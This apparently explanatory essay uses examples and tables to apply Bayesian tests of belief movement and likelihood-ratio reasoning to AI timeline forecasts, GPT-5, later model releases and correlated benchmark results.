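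A forecaster might move their probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and up to 50% again. Each change adds 0.3² = 0.09 of movement, for a total of 0.27. Their initial uncertainty was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which was also the total movement to expect before the question resolved. They have already exceeded that by more than two thirds, and their uncertainty has risen to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They should therefore expect another 0.25 of movement before the answer is known.

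Overreaction tends to produce records like this. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, when people give new signals too much weight, or their prior too little, their beliefs move more than their uncertainty falls. When people underreact, their beliefs move less than their uncertainty falls. In data from a forecasting tournament, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than coherent updating would produce on average.

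### What one record can prove

The swings between 20% and 50% do not prove that the forecaster is irrational, because the theorem is about an average. In the coin example, half of the sequences have above-average movement.

Carlsmith's bounds show roughly how unusual the swings are. A coherent forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%. The chance of then falling back to 20% is at most 62.5%, since the probability of non-arrival would have to rise from 50% to 80%. The second climb again has at most a 40% chance. Multiplying these gives at most a 10% chance for the whole sequence, so the record is somewhat surprising but far from impossible. One more fall and rise would lower the bound to 2.5%. A pattern that improbable would be strong evidence against a forecaster if a critic had named it in advance, but a critic who looks at the record first can always find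 something improbable in it.

Critics can choose total movement as their measure beforehand. Augenblick and Rabin give cut-offs that a coherent person would exceed at most 5% of the time. The simpler cut-off uses only the fact that movement is never negative. For example, movement starting from 50% can't have more than a 5% chance of exceeding 5, because average movement would then be above 0.25. A limit on the variance of movement gives a tighter cut-off. The row for 20% shows the results of their formulas for the example.

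| Starting probability | Expected movement | Simple cut-off | Tighter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 5 | 2.69 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 3.2 | 2.18 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.8 | 1.64 |

A forecaster who began at 20% would need 25 swings of 30 points to exceed the cut-off of 2.18. The cut-offs are so high because they allow for the strangest possible sequence of evidence. For a starting probability of 50%, Augenblick and Rabin believe the true limit is closer to 1.31, and in a simulation with a steady supply of equally noisy signals, the limit was about 0.65.

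By contrast, a single record of small changes cannot show that a forecaster underreacted, however small the changes are. Their example is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe on one of the many days before an election. If he starts with a 50% chance and never slips, an observer's probability rises to 100% in tiny steps whose squares sum to almost zero. Similarly, someone whose probability of AGI by 2030 drifts from 20% to zero as the deadline nears without AGI may have been coherent, or may have ignored every piece of news.

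Records from many questions can be tested together. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 across all questions before applying an ordinary statistical test. The expected movement for a question that starts at 20% is 0.16, so reaching 3 takes about 19 such questions. Ten deadlines for the same milestone count as fewer than ten independent questions, because the same news moves them all. Rounding also affects measured movement. In one simulation, rounding to the nearest 10% increased it by about 9%, although the size and direction of the effect varied with the set-up.

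*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* applies the theorem to forecasts on the Metaculus platform, using data from March 2023. On 199 questions about AI, movement in the second half of each question's life averaged 0.022, while uncertainty fell by an average of 0.014. The post concludes that the data do not rule out Bayesian updating. This is only weakly reassuring, because the post tests each question separately and movement was about 50% larger than the fall in uncertainty. The excess movement is not good evidence of overreaction either, because the sample also includes questions about numerical quantities, for which p(1 − p) is the wrong measure of uncertainty.

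### Why median dates are not enough

Much of the public record on AI timelines consists of dates. The AI Futures Project has more past data on its members' median dates for AGI than on any other summary of their views. It lists Lifland's median as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July, 2035 in November, and January 2035 in January 2026. The dates alone don't show whether moving the median four years later within seven months was too large a change.

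Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however wild, is likely for some person with coherent beliefs. Suppose someone's expected value for a quantity bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the quantity has to be 0 or 1, this is practically impossible for a coherent person. If it could be ten billion or minus ten billion, each bounce can be almost certain, because a tiny chance of an enormous value in the other direction balances it. Probabilities can be tested for coherence only because they have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Augenblick and Lazarus describe a similar problem in finance, where volatile prices alone cannot show that investors are irrational.

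For other quantities, the spread of the distribution provides the scale for judging movement. Expected movement in a mean equals the expected fall in the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If Lifland's dates had been means, his two delays of two years would have added 2² + 2² = 8 squared years of movement. With a standard deviation of two years, the variance would have been 4, and he would have moved twice as much in seven months as he should have expected to move before AGI arrived. With a standard deviation of ten years, the variance would have been 100, and he would have moved only 8% of the expected amount. A wide spread is more plausible for him, given that 43 years separated the 10% and 90% points of his later forecast for a machine that could replace software engineers.

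AGI can't arrive in the past, so dates have a lower limit. This helps a little by making repeated large delays in the mean date less likely. But there is no latest possible date, so the variance can still be arbitrarily large.

Medians are harder to test than means because they are not martingales. A comment under *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* attributes this to the median not being a linear function, so averaging two distributions does not average their medians. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The median arrival is in the seventh year from now, and the mean is in the tenth. The first year has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, which would move both a year later. If AGI does arrive that year, the mean moves nine years earlier and the median six. The expected change is therefore zero for the mean, but 0.3 years later for the median.

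- Expected change in the mean: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0
- Expected change in the median: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 years later

This forecaster is perfectly coherent and expects, on average, to push the median back every year.

A median can also change a lot when beliefs hardly change. Augenblick and Rabin describe two politicians who take turns risking a gaffe that would lose them the election. If each turn carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the first politician's chance of winning alternates between 49.975% and 50.025%, with a 90% chance that this continues for at least a hundred turns. If a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 moved like that for a hundred turns, and they thought AGI would otherwise come after 2060, their median would jump by at least 25 years a hundred times, even though the probability never moved by more than 0.05 percentage points.

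A chart of median dates can therefore show which way people moved, but not whether they moved too far. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, most forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The chart also shows 80% ranges, but the author had to guess or extrapolate many of them from what each person had published.

The simplest remedy is to update the probability for the same milestone and the same deadline each time. Redwood Research's cut from 25% to 15% for the start of 2029 is an example. It added 0.01 of movement, about 5% of what the forecast's author should have expected over the life of that question. Publishing a whole distribution each time allows a fuller test, because the theorem also holds when movement and uncertainty are summed over all possible arrival years.

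### Many small steps or a few large ones

People who accept all this still disagree about how beliefs should change from week to week. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa argues that a well-calibrated person who thinks about AI a lot will often change their estimate by a percentage point. He imagines a probability that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.0001 of movement, and the expected total is 0.25, so reaching either end takes 2,500 steps on average. Over ten years, that is four or five steps a week.

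Because changes are squared, the number of steps needed depends heavily on their size. Starting from 20%, it takes an average of 1,600 one-point steps, 64 five-point steps, or 16 ten-point steps to reach 0% or 100%. One participant in the discussion noticed that his own probability of catastrophe often moved by five points within one to three weeks. He calculated that he should expect to make about a hundred such moves in ten years, and concluded that he was updating too much. At one move every two weeks, he would make 260 in that time, for a total movement of 0.65 against an expected 0.25. He attributed most of the changes to uncertainty about his own reasoning rather than to events.

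A critic of Kwa's argument described a forecaster for whom small steps would be wrong. This forecaster gives a 50% chance that a catastrophe will strike without warning at a random moment in the next ten years, and no chance after that. Each week without a catastrophe lowers the estimate by a tenth or two of a percentage point. Only the catastrophe itself can move the estimate by more than a point in a week, so the expected number of such weeks is 0.5, whereas Kwa's model has thousands of one-point steps. Both forecasters satisfy the martingale property and the movement theorem, neither of which determines the size of the steps.

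Kwa replied that his conclusion does not depend on perfectly even steps. The S&P 500 share index often moves by 1% in a week, but it moves by 10% only a couple of times a decade. He and the critic eventually agreed that if evidence arrives fairly steadily, one-point changes in most weeks are reasonable, even with some ten-point jumps. They also agreed that the model without warnings almost never fits a well-informed person. They advised against deliberately trying to make such changes, because worrying about individual news articles is a poor way to forecast.

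For an event with a distant deadline, another participant expected a slow decline as the date approaches, with occasional large rises when something makes the event more likely. By the theorem, someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, with four years left, should expect 0.16 of movement. Moving one point every week would produce only about 0.02, an eighth of that, so the rest has to come from bigger changes. A forecaster who expects clear warnings, such as agents taking over more and more of AI research, should expect much of the movement to come before AGI does. One who expects no warning should expect a gradual decline, with a small chance of one very large jump.

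## Releases that match the existing trend

Many new models score about where the existing trend predicted for their release date. Forecasters disagree about whether such a release should change anyone's timelines.

On one view, a release that matches the existing trend should not change a timeline estimate, because the estimate already allowed for it. In August 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that he thought OpenAI's model confirmed the existing trends, and he left his median for AGI at 2033. Wiblin reasoned the same way in July 2026 about METR's time horizon, which was still doubling every four months. He found the pace impressive but did not expect AGI sooner because of it, since he had predicted it.

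The opposing argument is that a result can be expected without being certain. Before the release, progress might have been slowing down or speeding up, and a model on the trend line makes both less likely. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) describes a senior employee of an AI company who lengthened his timelines for a similar reason. The employee had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also improve at tasks whose answers are hard to check. That could have led to very rapid progress, but during 2025 he came to think it would not happen.

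### A model with three hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster called Ana thinks AI progress may be slowing, steady or accelerating. The table gives invented numbers for her beliefs before and after an on-trend release.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of an on-trend release | Posterior | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 (1/7) | 2% | 20% |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.71 (5/7) | 20% | 70% |
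| Acceleration | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.14 (1/7) | 60% | 95% |

Overall, she gave an on-trend release a 42% chance (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3). Dividing each of the three products by 0.42 gives the posteriors. Averaging over the hypotheses gives her probability of AGI by each date:

- By 2030, before: 0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 22.6%
- By 2030, after: 1/7 × 2% + 5/7 × 20% + 1/7 × 60% = 23.1%
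- By 2040, before: 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 60%
- By 2040, after: 1/7 × 20% + 5/7 × 70% + 1/7 × 95% = 66%

Ana has learned a lot about the pace of progress, but her 2030 figure has barely changed, because a slowdown and an acceleration both became less likely and the two effects almost cancel. Her 2040 figure has risen, because AGI is fairly likely by then unless progress slows, and a slowdown is now half as likely as before.

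Ben differs from Ana only in his priors, which are 0.1 for a slowdown, 0.4 for steady progress and 0.5 for acceleration. After the same release, his probability of AGI falls from 38% to 34% for 2030 and from 78% to 77% for 2040. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but if probability builds up evenly through the 2030s, Ana's median moves about a year earlier and Ben's about nine months later.

The drop in Ben's 2030 estimate follows from the averaging rule for coherent forecasts. Suppose a model well above the trend had a 60% chance of appearing if progress was accelerating, 20% if it was steady and 5% if it was slowing. Seeing such a model would have raised his estimate to 51%, so at least one other result has to lower it.

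The example also shows how Wildeford could leave his median unchanged even though he wrote that GPT-5 counted strongly against very fast progress from reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. His median could stay the same if a stall also became less likely, as it did for Ana.

One reader of his post proposed a general rule that an on-trend result should leave the mean arrival date unchanged and narrow the spread around it. Since the median usually comes before the mean, the median should then move slightly later. This roughly describes Ben's case but not Ana's. The slowdown scenario contained most of her very late dates, so making it less likely probably moves her mean earlier too, contrary to the rule's assumption that the mean stays fixed.

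### GPT-5: the forecasts and the result

People had expected a leap because of OpenAI's version numbers. GPT-3 was the first model in the series that people found useful, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help programmers. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, which scored well above what forecasters had expected on tests.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on GPT-5, had published his expectations a few weeks before the release in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*. He had earlier seen several reasons to expect fast progress that year. Companies were still using little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it quickly. OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to train models for long software tasks. And some large training runs might have failed for reasons that engineers could fix. By July he had become more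 doubtful, partly because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had performed worse than these arguments implied.

His median for GPT-5 was a time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes. OpenAI had released o3, with a horizon of an hour and a half, about four months before GPT-5 was due. On the faster trend since 2024, horizons doubled every four months, which gave three hours for GPT-5. He went slightly lower because he thought a result below the trend was more likely than one above it. A horizon of more than six hours would have been a sign of fast progress. Wildeford's model predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours.

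METR's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range from 1 hour to 4.5 hours. Both forecasters had come close. In Wildeford's survey of other tests, GPT-5's advance on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, was also in line with the trend. The model was about level with its competitors on science questions and scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on software repair.

Starting from o3, the older seven-month doubling time would have given GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 14 minutes, and the four-month doubling time would have given three hours. The first is closer to METR's estimate, but METR's range includes both, as well as o3's own score. GPT-5 was therefore good evidence against a jump to six hours, but very weak evidence about which trend AI was following. Greenblatt had warned before the release that a model far above the trend would be easy to recognise, but that a two-hour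 horizon would be hard to tell from a three-hour one.

The public disappointment had little to do with these measurements. The Epoch Capabilities Index put GPT-5 in the middle of the faster trend that had begun in 2024, yet in January 2026 Wiblin described a story, popular among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 showed AI progress had more or less stopped. The disappointment came partly from the model's name. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 since GPT-4, and had considered calling each of them GPT-5, according to rumours that Wildeford repeats. GPT-5 was a few months of progress over o3, but its horizon was 27 times that of GPT-4, which was about five minutes. A forecaster should compare a new model with the prediction for its date, which doesn't depend on how many models were released in between.

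### Greenblatt's revision

On 20 August 2025, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. He cut his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%, a ratio of about 0.82.

Much like Ben, he had begun the year giving substantial weight to an acceleration. He had thought the time horizon could reach eight hours by August, but it fell short. According to Redwood Research, it had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Progress was only a little faster than before, and o3 alone might account for the difference. Several companies had also completed training runs much larger than GPT-4's without producing a large jump.

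He then worked out what automation by 2029 would require:

- AI would probably have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That meant a doubling time of about 96 days, and he gave it a 25% chance. At the 170 days he thought more likely, it would take four years.
- Going from there to full automation of research engineering would probably take well over a year, even with AI helping.
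- Going from automated engineering to automated research might take another three months to a year and a half.

This is why the probability of the nearer date fell more. Steady progress would not complete all three stages by 2029, so most of the remaining ways to reach automation before 2028 required a breakthrough that departed from the trend.

Greenblatt also saw a case for raising the 2033 figure. Progress might have begun to level off soon after GPT-4, and another year on or above the trend made that less likely. The same effect raised Ana's figure for 2040. He judged that the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed this effect, but it still shows in his numbers. His probability for the years from 2029 to 2032 rose by a fifth, from 25% to 30%, while his probability for 2033 or later rose by only a tenth, from 50% to 55%. The evidence therefore slightly favoured arrival between 2029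 and 2032 over arrival later.

### Was it too much for one model?

One reader objected that Greenblatt had relied too heavily on a single release from a company that may have wanted a cheap model. If OpenAI was likely to release a modest model even while its research was accelerating, the chance of an on-trend release under acceleration might be 0.5, rather than the 0.3 Ben assumed. His probability of AGI by 2030 would then go from 38% to 39%, so he would have no reason to lower it.

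How likely that was depends on why GPT-5 seemed to lack a larger base model, the part of a system that comes from its initial training on text. Wildeford inferred that it lacked one from how fast it answered. He thought OpenAI might have chosen speed over ability, or might have found that a larger base model didn't help. Greenblatt thought the second explanation was more likely and counted it as some evidence that larger initial training runs were producing only small improvements.

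Greenblatt's better answer to the objection was that most of his update did not come from GPT-5. He had used the release to write up what he had learned during the year, and he agreed that a title about 2025 might have been more accurate. By Ben's numbers, a single on-trend release has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 for AGI by 2030, while three in a row have a combined ratio of 0.55, close to Greenblatt's 0.53. A revision of that size would be hard to justify from GPT-5 alone, but it is reasonable for most of a year in which several companies could have produced a jump and none did.

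Other people drew different conclusions from the same news. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2029 that August, after a conversation with Greenblatt, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026). One of Greenblatt's readers, who had thought language models could never be enough for AGI, moved the other way. GPT-5's results in hacking tests made it seem possible to this reader that enough research effort could get them there. For someone with that doubt, steady progress is mainly evidence that language models can keep improving.

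### When on-trend results stop mattering

If model after model matches the trend, each new one eventually changes the estimate less than the one before. The table continues the example, assuming that each release is independent evidence.

| On-trend releases so far | Ana, by 2030 | Ben, by 2030 | Ana, by 2040 | Ben, by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 33.8% | 66.4% | 76.7% |
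| 2 | 22.4% | 29.0% | 69.3% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 25.2% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 22.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

Both forecasters' estimates approach 20% for 2030 and 70% for 2040, the figures for steady progress. The fourth release adds only 0.1 percentage points to Ana's 2040 estimate, because by then she gives a slowdown less than a 1% chance and acceleration about 2%. Ben is still updating, because he initially gave acceleration more weight than Ana did. His 2030 estimate falls more after the second release than after the first.

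On-trend releases make a predicted slowdown less likely only if the slowdown should already have begun. Wiblin expects that by 2030 the AI industry will be using such a large share of the world's chips that it can't keep expanding as quickly, and he thinks progress may slow after that. Someone whose long timelines rest on this argument would have predicted on-trend models in 2025 and 2026 as confidently as someone who expects steady progress to continue, so those models shouldn't change that person's timelines.

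On-trend releases are also uninformative if the main doubt is whether the trend leads to the milestone at all. Suppose Ana is now certain that progress is steady, but sees only a 60% chance that skill at METR's tasks carries over to messier work. She might put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95% if it does and 32.5% if it doesn't, which averages to her 70% estimate. A model with an on-trend time horizon is equally likely in both cases, so she could see ten of them and stay at 70%. Evidence about messy work would be more useful. Wiblin says he would update a great deal if the shops that researchers have put under AI management began to make a profit.

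The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has had this problem. It originally estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending METR's trend to the time horizon required for that milestone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knew what that horizon should be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give the most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers, because the speedup expected at the milestone is less uncertain than the required time horizon.

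### Which trend?

Forecasters sometimes disagree about an on-trend release because they expected different trends. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines partly because new models had continued the fast trend since 2024. Three months later, Wiblin, who had expected a doubling time of about 4 months, did not treat the same trend as news. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 5.5 months, so a model on the 4-month trend showed faster progress than they had expected. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

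That was one of several reasons why Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he reduced the time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. A model that matches a well-known trend can therefore justify a revision if the forecaster had predicted something different. A later model on the same trend can't justify another revision for the same reason, because a forecaster who has adopted the four-month trend should already expect the next model to follow it.

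### The revisions after 2026

By April 2026, Greenblatt had reversed his cut. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from 15%. The deadline is unchanged, and the implied likelihood ratio is about 2, which almost exactly cancels the ratio of 0.53 from the previous August.

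On-trend releases did not cause this reversal. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations. He did not think this meant much by itself, since some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. But then Opus 4.6 was above his expectations again, and the next two Codex models probably were too. He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the systems could check their own work with little effort.

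The most important mistake Greenblatt identified was underestimating AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. He had thought it would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he now thought it was about 20 times as long. A reader who compared his forecasts noticed that the trend could explain little of the change in his timeline. At the latest doubling time, AI would reach month-long tasks with 80% reliability in February 2029, only about six months earlier than the August post implied, yet Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved two years. He answered that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in AI research, and an earlier point at which each doubling becomes easier than the last.

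Lowering his estimate after GPT-5 could still have been reasonable, even though his April estimate was within a point of his original 25%, because the models that led him to raise it again did not exist in August 2025. The reversal was not surprising either, since a coherent forecaster at 15% can give up to a 58% chance to reaching 26% at some point. His two changes add up to 0.022 of belief movement, about an eighth of what he should have expected over the life of the question when he started at 25%.

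A better criticism is that he may have treated a late development as an unlikely one. A commenter on his July post had warned about this, pointing out that in mid-2022 some well-informed people wondered whether progress in language models was stalling, because nobody had yet turned them into a popular chatbot. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. The commenter thought that more reinforcement learning on software tasks might also produce a jump, only later than people had hoped. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. If a development was expected within two years, its absence after eight months should move much of its probability to the following months and only some of it to "never".

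Kokotajlo's forecasts changed in a similar way. By January 2026, his median for AGI had moved from the end of 2029 to December 2030. In April, it moved earlier, to about mid-2029.

Whether Greenblatt's cut made his forecast more accurate will depend on whether full automation arrives by the start of 2029. A common scoring rule sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, the cut will have raised his penalty from 0.56 to 0.72 if full automation arrives by then, or lowered it from 0.06 to 0.02 if it doesn't.

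## Several signals from one development

A major release brings many results at once. When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A forecaster who gave each result a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied the ratios would get about 2,200, enough to raise a 1% chance of AGI by some date to 96%. No launch table justifies so large an update, and the mistake is in multiplying the ratios.

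### When ratios multiply

Likelihood ratios may be multiplied only if the results are conditionally independent. This means that once it is settled which hypothesis is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. For results A and B under short timelines (S):

P(A and B given S) = P(A given S) × P(B given S)

The same must hold under long timelines (L). If it doesn't, the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

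Ratio for A and B = [P(A given S) / P(A given L)] × [P(B given A and S) / P(B given A and L)]

Suppose a model does well on a mathematics test, and that this result had a probability of 0.6 under short timelines and 0.4 under long ones. The result multiplies the odds of short timelines by 1.5. The company then reports a second test with similar problems. A model that passed the first will probably pass the second whatever the timelines are, say with probability 0.95 under short ones and 0.93 under long ones, so the second result multiplies the odds by only 1.02. Together the two results multiply the odds by 1.53, whereas treating them as independent and applying the factor of 1.5 twice would give 2.25.

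Two results should be discounted for what they share, such as the same model, training data or testers. The exception is when they are correlated only because short timelines make both more likely, which is no reason for a discount.

### Ten gains on ten benchmarks

Suppose a new model improves on ten benchmarks, and each gain would have a ratio of 1.5 by itself. If the gains were conditionally independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. If they overlap, a standard formula gives the number of independent signals they are worth:

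Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of results and r is the correlation between their errors. With ten results and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. The combined ratio is then 1.5 to the power of 1.2, or about 1.6.

| Correlation | Effective number of signals | Combined ratio | A 20% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 58 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 52% |
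| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 27% |

The formula comes from treating each benchmark as a noisy reading of one quantity, how far AI has advanced. If the errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the error variance by n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so the n readings are as precise as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many benchmarks the company adds. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand gains count as only about 1.25 independent ones.

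Using the effective number as an exponent is exact if the errors follow a normal distribution, all the benchmarks are equally reliable, every pair has the same correlation, and all the readings are equal. Real benchmarks meet none of these conditions. For example, if nine scores rise and the tenth falls, the fall may be the most informative result, but the formula can't account for it. The formula is still a useful check against simply multiplying ten ratios.

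### How much benchmarks share

Benchmark scores overlap a great deal, and the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this overlap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that a single number can describe each model's ability. The paper reports that this number predicts scores on individual tests well, although some models are stronger in one field and weaker in another.

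Several researchers have measured the overlap by finding the single underlying factor that explains the most variation between models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers recent leading models, found that this factor explains 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, found 75%. Epoch AI found a lower share, about half, in the data behind its own index, after estimating the many missing scores using similar models. It also found a much weaker second factor, on which models score high if they are good at working as agents but poor at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI called this factor "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised it as a description of Anthropic's Claude models.

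If every pair of tests had the same correlation, the effective number of signals would be one divided by the main factor's share. That is about 1.3 for the two higher estimates and 2 for Epoch AI's.

Those numbers are probably too low for a forecaster's purposes. Epoch AI gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields, but it warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. A forecaster already expects newer models to do better, so the relevant correlation is between beating the trend on one test and beating it on others. That correlation could be well below 0.8. Even at 0.2, though, ten gains count as fewer than four independent ones.

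Why scores rise together also matters. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers train each one. A broad gain in the deep world should extend to untested tasks, including some that AGI requires. In the contingent world, it mainly shows that the developer worked on the tests' subjects, which is weaker evidence about everything else.

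Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, but leaves the question open.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported scores of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of that benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the games, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The harness that produced the higher score also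 preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

These are two measurements of one model on the same games, so they cannot count as two advances. Much of the gap was not new information, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

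Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

The 98% score on FrontierMath adds less evidence than it seems to. A score so close to the maximum doesn't show how much harder the problems could be before the model would fail. FrontierMath results are also used to calculate the ECI, so a forecaster who counts both separately counts some of the same results twice.

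The ECI itself rose at close to its usual rate. Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so thirteen months of growth at that rate would bring the frontier to about 165. Astra scored 167. The two-point difference represents less than two months of progress, and Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual models are often three to five points wide. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its own composite index. That index is a useful check on the ECI, but it adds little independent evidence because it also averages Astra's test scores.

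Astra therefore provides roughly two pieces of evidence about timelines. Its general ability stayed close to the trend, so people who expected that should change their estimates little. Its jump on ARC-AGI-3 was much larger than the trend implied, and should most affect the estimates of people who doubted that current methods could produce a model that learns unfamiliar rules efficiently. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

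Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and gives a ratio of 1.5 to each of five headlines: the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, FrontierMath, the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. Multiplying the ratios raises the estimate to 65%. If the forecaster instead gives 1.5 to the like-for-like jump and 1 to the on-trend indices, the estimate rises to 27%.

### Wiblin's list for 2026

Forecasters face the same problem when they add up several months of news. In July 2026, Wiblin assessed eight developments and concluded that together they had shortened his timeline to AGI by about a year.

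| Development | Effect on his timeline | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Very useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed | Shorter | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| AI revenue grew even faster than almost anyone expected | Shorter | Customers paying for those agents |
| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work | Shorter | The agents, then Mythos |
| Mythos moved the frontier three months ahead of schedule | Shorter | A larger model, trained from scratch |
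| Longer reasoning was less costly than he had believed | Shorter | A correction to his own January argument |
| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear | Strength in mathematics, which he expected |
| Time horizons kept doubling every four months | None | The existing trend |
| AI remained bad at messy real-world work | Longer | Little training on work with slow, unclear feedback |

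Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, and growth at its recent pace would have multiplied that about 85 times in a year. But high revenue is much less surprising once a forecaster knows that companies can hand whole projects to coding agents. Revenue still adds something to the forecast, because it shows that customers find the agents worth paying for and it funds larger training runs. The right ratio for revenue is the one that remains after the forecaster has counted the agents.

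Anthropic's report overlaps with two other rows. Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months, and Wiblin thinks most of the jump came from the switch to Mythos. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos brought six months of progress in three, after which progress seemed to return to its old rate. Wiblin attributes the speed-up to Mythos's size, rumoured to be about five times that of the previous Opus models. If he is right, Mythos was a single jump, of a kind that will recur every year or two, and forecasters shouldn't treat the faster progress as a new rate.

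The reasoning-cost row reflects Wiblin partly reversing an earlier update, not a new AI ability. In January, he argued that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models use more computation on each question, and that AI labour was therefore on course to cost more than human labour. He took this as a reason for longer timelines. Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, the cost of a successful AI run stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer. Wiblin called this one analysis of one benchmark, but it led him to withdraw much of his earlier update. Someone who never accepted the January argument shouldn't shorten their timeline because of this row.

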